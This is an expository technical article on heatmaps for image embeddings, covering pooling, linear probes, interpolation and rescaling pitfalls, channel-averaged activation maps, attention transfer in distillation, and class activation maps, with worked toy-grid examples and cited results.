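# Activation maps, attention maps and linear probes for image embeddings, and how far they explain a network

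## From image to embedding, and what a heatmap claims

An image embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred to a few thousand, that a neural network computes from a picture. Photo search compares embeddings to find similar pictures, and a classifier takes an embedding and returns a label. The individual numbers in an embedding are not labelled with meanings. To find out which parts of a picture an embedding reflects, people lay a heatmap over the picture, with warm colours where some quantity is high and cool colours where it is low.

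Heatmaps from different methods look much alike, but the quantities they show vary a great deal. To tell these quantities apart, a reader needs to know roughly how the network turns pixels into an embedding. In outline, the network computes a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image, and then reduces the grid to a single vector, the embedding.

### Two ways to a feature grid

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image, and each filter computes one number at every place it visits. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones. Some layers move their filters two steps at a time, which halves the height and width of the output. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard example, ResNet. It takes a crop of 224×224 pixels and shrinks it through grids of 112×112, 56×56, 28×28 and 14×14 places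 down to 7×7. In the 50-layer version, ResNet-50, each of the 49 places in the last grid holds 2,048 numbers. These numbers form the feature vector of that place, and each coordinate of the vector is a channel. The feature grid is the whole array of these vectors, just before the network combines them.

Each cell of the 7×7 grid corresponds to a block of 32×32 pixels. Its feature vector depends on a wider area, because every filter combines values from neighbouring positions and the area covered grows with each layer.

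A vision transformer first splits the image into patches, which in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) are 16×16 pixels each, so a 224×224 image gives a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in their Base model), and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The vectors then pass through twelve layers of self-attention, in which every vector takes in a weighted average of information from all the others. A vector that started as one patch is called a patch token, and the 196 patch tokens, arranged in the patches' original positions, form the transformer's feature grid.

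Location means less in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image self-attention combines information, and found that some attention heads (parallel copies of the operation within a layer) already range over most of the image in the lowest layers. A patch token can therefore carry information from anywhere in the image, though its place in the grid shows where it started.

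### From the grid to one vector

Earlier convolutional networks flattened the last grid into one long vector and passed it to fully connected layers, so each location had its own weights. In *Network In Network*, Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) proposed average pooling instead, which takes the mean of each channel over all locations. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network had a test error of 10.41% with average pooling, 11.59% with a fully connected layer, and 10.88% with a fully connected layer regularised with dropout. They wrote that average pooling "sums out the spatial information", and they saw this as an advantage because a classifier should still recognise an object that has moved slightly. ResNet uses the same design, with average pooling followed by one linear layer that scores 1,000 classes. The main alternative is max pooling, which keeps only the largest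 value in each channel.

The consequences are easy to check on a toy grid with three channels and four locations, *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below them.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (top left) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| *b* (top right) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *c* (bottom left) | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| *d* (bottom right) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 6 | 3 | 2 |

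With average pooling the embedding is (2, 1, 1). In general, for feature vectors *f*₁ to *f*ₙ at *n* locations, the pooled embedding is

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i .$$

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the embedding is (2, 1, 1) for all 24 possible arrangements of the four vectors. A grid with (2, 1, 1) at all four locations would also produce it. Because the embedding alone cannot reveal that the large value in channel 1 came from the bottom left, a heatmap of a pooled embedding needs another source of information. One source is the grid before pooling, which still has a separate vector for each location. Another is the image, which can be tested by covering one part at a time, running the network again on each altered copy, and recording how much the embedding changes. This method requires no access to the grid. Max pooling also discards order, and it loses more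 information than averaging does. Its embedding, (6, 3, 2), takes all its values from *a* and *c*, so it retains nothing from *b* or *d*.

Many vision transformers use a class token instead of pooling. Dosovitskiy and colleagues add this extra vector, which belongs to no patch, to the sequence of patch tokens. It gathers information from the patch tokens in every layer, and its final state serves as the embedding. They also tried averaging the patch tokens, which did very badly at first. They traced the failure to the learning rate, and after they corrected it, the two designs performed about equally well.

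Anyone drawing a map from a model with a class token can easily pick the wrong patch tokens. In the original model's equations, the embedding depends only on the class token's output, so the patch tokens that enter the last layer affect it but those that leave the layer do not. Position vectors are added only at the start, so shuffling the patch tokens just before the last layer would leave the class token unchanged, much as shuffling the toy grid leaves its average unchanged.

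Pooling generally discards location, but a network can learn to preserve it by making different channels respond to different places. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed small CIFAR-10 pictures at different positions on a black canvas and trained a ResNet-18 to predict the position from the averaged channels alone. Its accuracy was 100% with 9, 25 and 49 possible positions. When they shuffled the order of the channels after pooling, accuracy fell to 78.8%, 37.8% and 21.4% respectively (with the image border padded with zeros), which is still above chance.

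This is consistent with the arithmetic. Shuffling a finished grid leaves the embedding unchanged, but moving an object in the picture makes the network compute different feature vectors. The experiment means that an embedding's channels can encode position. The embedding still has no spatial layout on which to draw a heatmap, unless someone works out which channels represent which places.

### The linear probe

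A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the features of a frozen network. A researcher runs labelled images through the network, stores their embeddings, and fits a weight vector *w* and a constant *β* so that the score

$$s = w \cdot z + \beta$$

is high for images with some property and low for images without it. The network's own weights never change. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a version of this as a cheap test of their models: they fitted a regularised least-squares regression from the frozen embeddings of a few training images to targets of −1 and 1, one target per class, which has an exact solution and needs no further training of the network.

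The last layer of a ResNet has the same mathematical form as a linear probe, but it is trained together with the rest of the network, and its scores are the network's output. A probe is trained afterwards and isn't part of the network. If it succeeds, a weighted sum of the embedding's values can pick out the property, but that doesn't show that any part of the network uses it.

### From 49 numbers to a smooth overlay

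A 7×7 grid has only 49 values for an image of 50,176 pixels, so interpolation is used to give every pixel a value. Nearest-neighbour interpolation gives each pixel the value of the closest cell, producing a mosaic of 32×32-pixel squares. Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring cells according to distance, producing the soft blobs familiar from published figures. *Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows both for a ResNet-50 and a photograph of a bald eagle, using Grad-CAM, a common method that weights channels by the gradient of a class score. The Grad-CAM map looks distorted and noisy, more so with nearest-neighbour interpolation, although both versions start from the same network values.

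In the toy grid, channel 1 has the value 6 at *c* and 1 at *d*. Bilinear interpolation puts 3.5 halfway between them, where the network computed no value. *CAMERAS* (2021) argues that the interpolation error tends to grow with the increase in size, and 7 to 224 is a large increase. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) proposes spreading each cell's value over the pixels with a bell-shaped weighting, so that distant cells also influence a pixel. It presents this as a more natural account of how cells relate to pixels. This may describe the network better, but it makes the picture even smoother, and no interpolation formula can add detail that the grid lacks.

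*FeatUp* (2024) increases the resolution of class activation maps (heatmaps made with a network's own classifier weights), which it argues cannot resolve small objects. It uses a trained upsampler to enlarge a transformer's features from 14×14 to 224×224, then applies the classifier to the enlarged features. The maps are sharper, but the added detail depends on a second trained model.

After interpolation comes rescaling. Colour scales need a fixed range, and the usual recipe stretches each map to its own minimum and maximum:

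$$m'_i = \frac{m_i - \min(m)}{\max(m) - \min(m)} .$$

Applying this to channel 1 of the toy grid, (1, 0, 6, 1), gives roughly (0.17, 0, 1, 0.17). A second image with values a hundred times smaller, (0.01, 0, 0.06, 0.01), gives the same heatmap. So does (−5, −6, 0, −5), where no value is above zero. If these were scores for the class "dog", the last image would contain no positive evidence of a dog anywhere, but its heatmap would still have a bright red spot at the bottom left.

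*Visual-TCAV* (2024) maps where a network's features match a chosen concept, and tests these maps on 200 images that contain a synthetic tag and 200 of the same classes without it. Rescaling each map to its own range could look competitive on images with the tag, but it substantially raised activation on images without it. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends using one scale for a whole set of maps, so that a weak map looks weak, and setting the top of that scale at the 99th percentile to limit the influence of extreme values. Even within a single map, one outlier can take up most of the colour range and leave everything else looking about equally important, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out.

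The sign of the values is often lost before any of this. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) uses two displays, one that takes absolute values and one that gives positive and negative values different colours. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of heatmap methods on convolutional networks and transformers, takes absolute values and then stretches every map to the range from 0 to 1. That is defensible for comparing how methods spread relevance over an image, but anyone who looked at such a map on its own could not tell strong evidence for a class from strong evidence against it. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that dividing by the maximum suits the human eye but is a poor basis for measuring how far two maps differ, because the maximum is a noisy statistic.

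### Three claims in one picture

Even when a heatmap uses a common scale and keeps the sign, a reader may take a bright region to mean that activations are large there, that some information can be read out there, or that the network's output depends on what is there. People often confuse these three claims, and the toy grid shows how much they can differ.

Suppose the network's own classifier scores "dog" with the weights (0, 1, 0), so that only channel 2 counts, and a researcher has fitted a probe for "grass" with the weights (0, 0, 1). The largest activations are at *c*, whose vector is (6, 0, 2). The grass probe's signal is also strongest at *c*, and half as strong at *b* and *d*. The dog score is 1, the second coordinate of the embedding. Location *a* supplies three quarters of it, *b* supplies the remaining quarter, and *c* adds nothing. Heatmaps of the activations, the grass probe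 and the dog score would all be correct about the quantities they plot, but the first two would mislead someone who wanted to know why the network answered "dog".

Even the map of the dog score shows only how the score depends on the feature vectors in the grid, not how it depends on the pixels. Setting the feature vector at *c* to zero leaves the score at 1, but painting over the pixels beneath *c* might change it, because the vector at *a* depends on pixels well outside its own block. To learn which parts of the image the output depends on, someone has to alter the image and run the network again.

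*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) raises the same difficulty for transformers: attention weights mark features as important regardless of the output class, and they help interpret a prediction only if the network uses those features to make it.

A map is faithful if it shows what the network's output depends on, and plausible if it highlights what a person would have highlighted. For example, if a network recognises cows by the pasture they stand in, a faithful map of its cow score highlights the grass, which looks like a mistake to a person. A map that highlights the cow instead would be plausible but unfaithful.

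Evaluations often measure both plausibility and faithfulness. Wall and colleagues, for instance, score their maps by overlap with the true outlines of objects, which measures plausibility. They also use insertion and deletion scores, which track the network's output as pixels appear or disappear in order of their rank in the map. These scores come closer to measuring faithfulness. A good overlap score is useful to anyone who wants to locate objects, but it is weak evidence of why the network gave its answer.

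### What "attention" refers to

The word "attention" adds to the confusion because it has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean a learned weighting that a network uses to compute its output. People also use it loosely for any heatmap drawn afterwards ("the model attends to the beak"). It can also mean human gaze. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) concerns models whose "saliency maps" are scored against the points where people's eyes rest, and such a map need not describe a classifier.

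In *CBAM*, Woo, Park and colleagues (2018) cite the way human vision concentrates on salient parts of a scene as motivation for a module they add to convolutional networks. The module computes one weight per channel and one weight per location, and multiplies the features by both. Adding it to a ResNet-50 cut the error on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, from 24.56% to 22.66%. The researchers then drew Grad-CAM heatmaps, observed that the improved networks "focus on target objects more properly", and conjectured that accurate attention explains part of the gain.

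The drop in error was measured, and the module's weights certainly take part in the computation. But the heatmaps come from a different procedure and do not display those weights, and "more properly" is a judgement of plausibility. The conjecture may well be right, but the heatmaps are not enough to confirm it. It is safer to reserve "attention map" for a heatmap of the weights that a transformer's attention layer gives to patches, and to name every other heatmap after the quantity it plots.

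## Channel-averaged activation maps in convolutional networks

The simplest heatmap of a convolutional network replaces the feature vector at each location of the feature grid with one number that measures how large the vector's entries are. It needs no labels or classifier. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) set out the formulas in *Paying More Attention to Attention* and called the results attention maps, although the networks they studied have no attention layers. They thought that maps of where a large network's activations are strongest might help train a small network.

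### Three ways to collapse the channels

Write $f_{i,k}$ for the value of channel $k$ at location $i$, in a grid with $C$ channels. The three maps are

$$F_{\text{sum}}(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{C}|f_{i,k}|,\qquad F^{p}_{\text{sum}}(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{C}|f_{i,k}|^{p},\qquad F^{p}_{\max}(i)=\max_{k}|f_{i,k}|^{p}.$$

The absolute values keep negative activations from cancelling positive ones. Dividing the first map by $C$ gives the mean absolute activation, which is, strictly, the channel-averaged map. Since $C$ is the same at every location, the heatmap looks identical after rescaling.

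All three maps are based on the paper's stated assumption that the absolute value of a neuron's activation "can be used as an indication about the importance of that neuron" for the given image.

The toy grid has the feature vectors (1, 3, 0) at *a*, (0, 1, 1) at *b*, (6, 0, 2) at *c* and (1, 0, 1) at *d*.

| | Sum | Sum of squares | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| *b* | 2 | 2 | 1 |
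| *c* | 8 | 40 | 6 |
| *d* | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Location *c* is brightest on every map. Its value is twice that of *a* with plain sums, four times with squared sums, and 16 times with fourth powers. At the fourth power, *a* is barely visible on the heatmap.

The formulas can also disagree about which location is brightest. A location with the vector (3, 3, 3) has a larger plain sum than one with (6, 0, 0), 9 against 6, but a smaller sum of squares, 27 against 36. Higher powers shift the ranking away from locations where many channels respond and towards those where a few respond strongly.

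### From edges to whole objects

Zagoruyko and Komodakis drew these maps for networks trained on several tasks, including object classification, object detection and face recognition. The high values fell on edges and similar low-level detail in the early layers, on parts such as eyes or wheels in the middle layers, and on whole objects in the last layers. In a face-recognition network, the maps from the middle layers peaked around the eyes, nose and lips, and the map from the last layers covered the full face.

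"Paying More Attention to Attention" compared three ImageNet classifiers with accuracies of 62%, 73% and 77.3%. The stronger networks' maps had peaks where the weaker networks' maps had none, and they tended to match the predicted objects better.

These observations come from looking at pictures, and the paper doesn't quantify the match. It calls the bright regions the "most discriminative" ones, but it doesn't test whether covering them hurts classification more than covering other regions. It also has no maps from untrained networks, so it is hard to say how much of the progression from edges to objects comes from training.

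### Training a student on its teacher's maps

The measured results concern knowledge distillation, which means training a small network (the student) with help from a larger, already trained one (the teacher). In plain distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities as well as the correct labels. Zagoruyko and Komodakis made the student reproduce the teacher's maps instead. They flattened each map into a vector, divided it by its own length, and added the distance between the student's version $u$ and the teacher's version $v$ to the usual classification loss:

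$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j}\left\|u_j-v_j\right\|_2 .$$

Here $j$ runs over the matched pairs of layers, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the map penalty. Dividing each map by its length removes the overall size of the activations, so the penalty is zero if the teacher's map is (10, 2, 40, 2) and the student's is (5, 1, 20, 1). The student may use quite different channels from its teacher, as long as its activation spreads over the image in the same proportions.

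On CIFAR-10 they tried four pairs of networks, using squared sums. The table shows the median test error over five runs, in percent. NIN is the Network-In-Network design, and WRN is a wide residual network whose name includes its depth and width factor.

| Student | Teacher | Student alone | Maps | Full activations | Plain distillation | Maps and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIN-thin | NIN-wide | 9.38 | 8.93 | 9.05 | 8.55 | 8.33 |
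| WRN-16-1 | WRN-16-2 | 8.77 | 7.93 | 8.51 | 7.41 | 7.51 |
| WRN-16-1 | WRN-40-1 | 8.77 | 8.25 | 8.62 | 8.39 | 8.01 |
| WRN-16-2 | WRN-40-2 | 6.31 | 5.85 | 6.24 | 6.08 | 5.71 |

Matching the maps reduced the error every time, and by more than matching the full activations did. In the second row, matching maps cut the error from 8.77% to 7.93%, while matching full activations cut it only to 8.51%. Zagoruyko and Komodakis concluded that the maps carry information that matters more for transfer. But a map is computed from the activations, so it can't contain any information they lack. A more likely reason is that matching every activation is too strict a constraint for a much smaller network.

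On ImageNet, with a ResNet-34 as teacher, the maps cut a ResNet-18's error from 30.4% to 29.3% without any tuning of the settings. The teacher's error was 26.1%.

So the map is a useful training signal, but other results in the same paper count against concluding that it must show why the teacher gives its answers. Four versions of the map gave nearly the same error for the WRN-16-1 student, even though their formulas can produce visibly different pictures: 7.99% with plain sums, 7.93% with squares, 8.09% with fourth powers and 8.08% with the maximum.

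Zagoruyko and Komodakis also tried a map made from gradients, which records how much the loss changes when a pixel changes slightly. This comes closer than an activation map to measuring what the output depends on, so it should reduce error more if good explanations make good training signals. On a small NIN, the gradient map cut the error from 13.5% to 12.1%, while the activation map cut it to 11.2%. These were single runs, and the activation map needed a differently built teacher. Another network reached 11.8% without a teacher, using only a penalty that made its gradient maps agree between an image and its mirror image. An extra constraint can evidently help for reasons unrelated to a teacher's knowledge. Training a student on maps from the wrong images would have been a good control, but the paper doesn't include one.

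The fine-tuning results show how easily an explanation based on attention can be made to fit a number. The networks learned to recognise bird species and indoor scenes. The paper's text says that maps did much better than plain distillation on birds and equally well on scenes, and suggests that attention to detail matters more for telling birds apart. The table shows the opposite pattern. On birds, both methods cut the error from 28.5% to 27%. On scenes, maps cut it from 28.2% to 27.1%, while distillation cut it only to 28.1%. If the table is right, maps had no advantage on birds to explain.

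Later work has weakened the case that activation maps are an especially good training signal. Zagoruyko and Komodakis could not get plain distillation to work on ImageNet, but *torchdistill* (2020), a software framework for distillation experiments, gained about 1.5 points from it with the same pair of networks. That is more than the 1.1 points from maps, though the training set-ups differed. *Estimating and Maximizing Mutual Information for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports little improvement from the maps when student and teacher have very different architectures. *Contrastive Representation Distillation via Multi-Scale Feature Decoupling* (2025) still uses distillation from maps as a baseline.

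Guo, Yan and colleagues (2023) object in *Class Attention Transfer Based Knowledge Distillation* that the original work never showed what role its maps play in classification. They trained student networks to copy class activation maps, which differ from class to class. One student reached 67.92% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of CIFAR, when it copied maps of 8×8 values, and 72.45% when the researchers first averaged the maps down to 2×2. The 2×2 maps were the better training target, but with only four values each, they would be of little use to anyone trying to see what the network relied on.

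### A probe with equal weights

Arithmetic gives a more direct answer to what the channel average describes. In a standard ResNet the last grid contains no negative values, because the final operation before pooling (a ReLU) replaces every negative number with zero. The absolute values then change nothing, and the channel-averaged map is

$$m_i=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} f_{i,k}=w\cdot f_i\qquad\text{with}\qquad w=\left(\tfrac{1}{C},\dots,\tfrac{1}{C}\right).$$

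This is a probe map, a heatmap of a linear classifier's weights multiplied by each feature vector, for a probe that gives every channel the same weight. Averaging it over the $n$ locations gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i = w\cdot z=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} z_k ,$$

where $z$ is the average-pooled embedding. The map therefore divides up the mean entry of the embedding among the locations. In the toy grid the embedding is (2, 1, 1), its mean entry is 4/3, and location *c* accounts for half of that. This is perfectly correct, but no ordinary task uses the mean entry of an embedding. A classifier weights the entries differently for each class, and a search system compares them one by one.

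Squared sums don't divide up even that number. The squared sum at a location is $f_i\cdot f_i$, so the "probe" would need different weights at every location, namely the feature vector there. The toy grid and the uniform grid pool to the same embedding, and the plain sums average 4 in both, but the squared sums average 13.5 in the toy grid and 6 in the uniform one. The squared sums therefore reflect differences that pooling erases, which the embedding can't depend on.

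Channel averaging gives every channel the same weight regardless of class, so a photograph of a dog beside a cat produces the same heatmap whether it is used to explain a prediction of "dog" or of "cat".

Channel-averaged maps can also make evidence against a class look like evidence for it. Suppose the classifier scores "cat" with the weights (−1, 1, 0). The four locations then contribute 2, 1, −6 and −1, which average to a score of −1. Location *c* is the brightest on the map, but its contribution of −6 is the strongest evidence in the image against "cat".

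The scale of each channel matters too, and it is partly arbitrary. Multiply channel 2 by ten everywhere, and divide every classifier weight on that channel by ten. Each class score stays exactly as it was, for every image, but the sums change from 4, 2, 8 and 2 to 31, 11, 8 and 2, and the peak moves from *c* to *a*. Two networks that give identical answers can thus have different channel-averaged maps, which means that the map can't be determined by what the answers depend on. (In vision transformers, a few patches with very large feature vectors cause further trouble for such averages.)

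Removing activations and measuring the damage can also test the assumption behind the map. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) did this for whole channels in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They took VGG-16, an older convolutional network, trained it further on 200 bird species, then removed each channel in turn and recorded the change in the loss. Because this is slow, they also tried faster ways to choose channels for removal. One used the mean activation, on the same reasoning that a small activation is unimportant. Another multiplied the activation by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the activation were zero. Pruning by this product worked better than pruning by the mean activation.

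This is because a channel can be very active without affecting the loss, so its mean activation is high but the product is zero. The experiment ranks channels over many images, not locations within one image, so it is indirect evidence about heatmaps. But Molchanov and colleagues mention that Figurnov and colleagues had independently developed a similar measure for locations.

### Using the map to build the embedding

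Bright locations in the channel sum do count for more in the embedding when a system uses the sum to weight them. Two methods for image retrieval, or photo search, work this way. Background clutter can lead a search to the wrong matches, so a quickly computed guess at where the main object lies is useful.

Kalantidis, Mellina and Osindero (2015), in *Cross-dimensional Weighting for Aggregated Deep Convolutional Features*, sum the channels at each location, divide the resulting map by its Euclidean length and take the square root of each value. They use these values to weight the feature vectors before summing them. In the toy grid the weights are about 0.65, 0.46, 0.92 and 0.46, so *c* gets 1.4 times the weight of *a*. The square root reduces the relative differences between locations, whereas the squaring in the distillation work increases them. A second set of weights favours channels that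 are active at few locations, much as a text search gives more weight to rare words.

They scored the method by mean average precision, which is close to 1 when the right pictures come first. With embeddings of 512 numbers, the two weightings together raised it from 0.786 to 0.797 on landmarks in Paris, from 0.697 to 0.708 on landmarks in Oxford, and from 0.839 to 0.851 on holiday photographs. With 128 numbers, the gain on Paris was larger, from 0.699 to 0.746. These gains are modest, and they don't show how much the channel sum contributed. R-MAC, a rival method that takes maxima over many regions of the grid, scored 0.830 on Paris with 512 numbers.

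Wei, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval*, keep or discard each location, whereas Kalantidis and colleagues use soft weights. They work on distinguishing similar categories, such as species of bird or models of car. They did not rely on single channels, because one channel in VGG-16 responded to the tail of a Pine Warbler and to the head of a Black-capped Vireo. They reasoned that a location where many channels respond is more likely to belong to an object. Their method sums the channels, keeps the locations above the map's mean, narrows these to the largest connected group, and pools the feature vectors there.

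To check the selection, they drew a box around it and counted the object as located if the area this box shared with the true box was more than half of their combined area. The table gives the percentage of objects located, with and without the largest-group step, and the mean average precision for the top retrieval result, in percent.

| | Located | Located without largest-group step | Retrieval, all locations | Retrieval, selected locations |
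|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.79 | 45.18 | 57.54 | 59.72 |
| Dogs | 78.86 | 68.67 | 69.98 | 74.86 |
| Aircraft | 94.91 | 59.83 | 47.37 | 53.26 |
| Cars | 90.96 | 79.36 | 34.88 | 38.24 |

This result is impressive for a method that uses no boxes or labels from these collections, but much of it depends on the largest-group step. Without that step, stray bright patches in the background stretch the box, and fewer than half of the birds count as located. The step works because these collections mostly show one main object per picture.

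Selection improved retrieval on all four collections. The method of Kalantidis and colleagues did better on cars, scoring 44.92% with an embedding a quarter as long. This may be due more to whitening, a rescaling step in their method, than to soft weights. When Wei and colleagues compressed and whitened a larger version of their own embedding, its score on cars rose from 40.12% to 50.14%.

Like any overlap score, the rate of located objects measures plausibility, and the selection can still discard evidence that a classifier uses. In the toy grid, the mean of the sums is 4, so only *c* passes the threshold and the new embedding is (6, 0, 2). The "dog" score from the first example depends only on channel 2, and it drops from 1 to 0 because all the evidence for it was at *a* and *b*.

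Other researchers have built the channel average into the network and trained with it. In *Parameter-Free Average Attention Improves Convolutional Neural Network Performance (Almost) Free of Charge*, Koerber (2022) multiplies the channel average by each channel's average over locations, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and scales the activations by it. This cut the CIFAR-10 error of a 164-layer ResNet from 5.46% to 4.76%, but that of a shallower, wider network only from 4.27% to 4.21%. In *Parameter-Free Spatial Attention Network for Person Re-Identification*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) turn the channel sums into weights with a softmax, which exaggerates differences so strongly that *c* in the toy grid would get 98% of the total. Adding this layer to a plain ResNet-50 that matches people across cameras raised the share of correct first matches from 84.8% to 87.4%. In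 the paper's examples, the network's class activation maps covered more of the body with the layer, instead of a single feature such as a handbag.

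## Class activation maps from a linear classifier on pooled features

The channel average weights all channels equally, whatever the class. A classifier has a separate set of weights for each class, and replacing the equal weights with one class's weights gives a map for that class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced this map in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* and named it the class activation map, or CAM. They wanted to locate objects in photographs with a network trained only on whole-image labels, without boxes drawn around the objects.

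### Dividing a score among locations

Take an average-pooled embedding $z$ and a linear classifier with weights $w$ and bias $\beta$. The class score is

$$s = w\cdot z+\beta = w\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\Big)+\beta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w\cdot f_i+\beta .$$

The last step works because pooling and the classifier are both linear, so it doesn't matter which comes first. The network averages the feature vectors and then applies the weights. Applying the weights at each location and averaging afterwards gives the same score, and the values at the separate locations, $m_i = w\cdot f_i$, are the class activation map. (Zhou and colleagues write pooling as a sum, which only multiplies everything by $n$, and they set the bias to zero because it hardly affected accuracy.)

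Suppose the toy grid's network scores "terrier" with the weights (0, 2, −1) and no bias.

| | Feature vector | Channel sum | Terrier map |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (1, 3, 0) | 4 | 6 |
| *b* | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| *c* | (6, 0, 2) | 8 | −2 |
| *d* | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| Average | (2, 1, 1) | 4 | 1 |

The map averages 1, the terrier score, and peaks at *a*. The strongest evidence against a terrier is at *c*, where the channel sum peaks.

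This division is exact. Replacing the feature vector at *a* with zeros, and leaving the other three unchanged, would lower the score by 6/4, from 1 to −0.5. The rescaling that moved the peak of the channel sum from *c* to *a* also doesn't change the map, because multiplying channel 2 by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves every product $w\cdot f_i$ the same.

The map omits the classifier's bias because the bias isn't tied to any location. With a bias of −3, the terrier score would be −2, but the map would be the same.

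The derivation doesn't hold for max pooling, because taking a maximum isn't linear. In the toy grid, *b* and *d* contribute nothing to a max-pooled score, but the formula $w\cdot f_i$ still gives them values of 1 and −1.

### The same map from a linear probe

The derivation doesn't depend on where the weights came from, so the weights of a linear probe on an average-pooled embedding can be projected back onto the grid in the same way. The resulting map divides the probe's score among the locations, but interpreting the probe's weights is harder.

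Researchers often standardise the embedding before they fit a probe, subtracting each channel's mean $\mu_k$ over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The map must then use different weights:

$$\sum_k w_k\,\frac{z_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}+\beta=\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\,z_k+\Big(\beta-\sum_k\frac{w_k\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\Big).$$

If the classifier was trained on standardized features, each weight has to be divided by its channel's standard deviation before it is applied to the raw feature grid, while the channel means only change the bias. Without the division, the map may look plausible, but it belongs to a different classifier. A probe with a hidden layer has no such map, and neither, in general, does a probe on a transformer's class token, because that token isn't an average of the patch tokens.

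Zhou and colleagues also made maps from probes. They froze their network, trained linear support vector machines (linear classifiers that seek the widest margin between classes) on its pooled features, and projected the weights back onto the feature maps. They trained one probe to distinguish outdoor scenes without text from 350 street photographs that contained it. In the examples they show, its maps highlight the lettering, although neither the network nor the probe was trained with boxes around words.

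For a probe that distinguished 200 species of bird, boxes drawn from its maps located the bird in 41.0% of images, compared with 5.5% by chance. Cropping the images to these boxes and retraining the probe raised its accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%. Cropping to hand-drawn boxes instead raised it to 70.5%.

The channel sums of Wei and colleagues, which use no classifier, located 76.79% of birds by the same overlap rule. The two systems used different networks and thresholds, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap in this direction makes sense. A probe recognises a species by the parts that set it apart from other birds, and those may be a small fraction of the animal.

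### Softmax leaves the map undetermined

Most classifiers pass their scores through a softmax, which turns the scores $s_1,\dots,s_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}} .$$

Adding the same number to every score changes the class activation map but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor.

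Adding (1, 0, 0) to the weights of every class raises all the scores for any image by that image's average in channel 1, which is 2 in the toy grid, so the probabilities don't change. But the terrier map changes from (6, 1, −2, −1) to (7, 1, 4, 0). Location *c* goes from being the strongest evidence against a terrier to the second-strongest evidence for one.

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, construct such changes and show that they can brighten a region or remove a highlighted one. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, state the general result that adding any single map to the maps of all classes does not change the probabilities.

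For a single image, suitable weights can usually produce any map. A ResNet-50 has 49 locations and 2,048 channels, so the 49 feature vectors are normally linearly independent. For any 49 numbers, there is then a vector $v$ that, when added to the weights of every class, changes the map at the 49 locations by those numbers. The same $v$ also changes the maps of all other images, so a misleading map would not arise by accident.

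With the usual loss, the gradient steps for the different classes' weights add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the part that all classes share during training. That part keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training penalises large weights. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to alter a network so that all class scores depend strongly on one corner of the last grid. The alteration changed heatmaps meant to find a football when they were computed from the scores, but not when they were computed from the probabilities. Further training would not remove it, because no error signal reaches it. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) had already made the same observation about gradients with respect to pixels.

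Mapping the difference between two classes fixes this, because anything added to both cancels out. Suppose "spaniel" has the weights (0, 2, −2), so the difference is (0, 0, 1).

| | Terrier | Spaniel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| *b* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *c* | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| *d* | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The terrier map peaks at *a*, but *a* supports both breeds equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The strongest evidence for "terrier" over "spaniel" is at *c*, which counts against a terrier but twice as much against a spaniel. The average of the difference map, plus any difference in biases, equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Adding (1, 0, 0) to both sets of weights doesn't change the difference map.

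With a thousand classes, each class has 999 difference maps, one for each rival. Setpal and Liu write a class's probability in terms of all these maps, and also propose a summary that subtracts the average map over all classes. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) subtracts either the mean of the rival scores or, for cases where one rival dominates, a smooth version of their maximum. A map can also be computed from the class's probability instead of its score. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) repeated earlier work on that idea, made some corrections, and got good results on vision transformers as well.

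A yes-or-no probe has a single score and no rivals, so this ambiguity doesn't arise for it.

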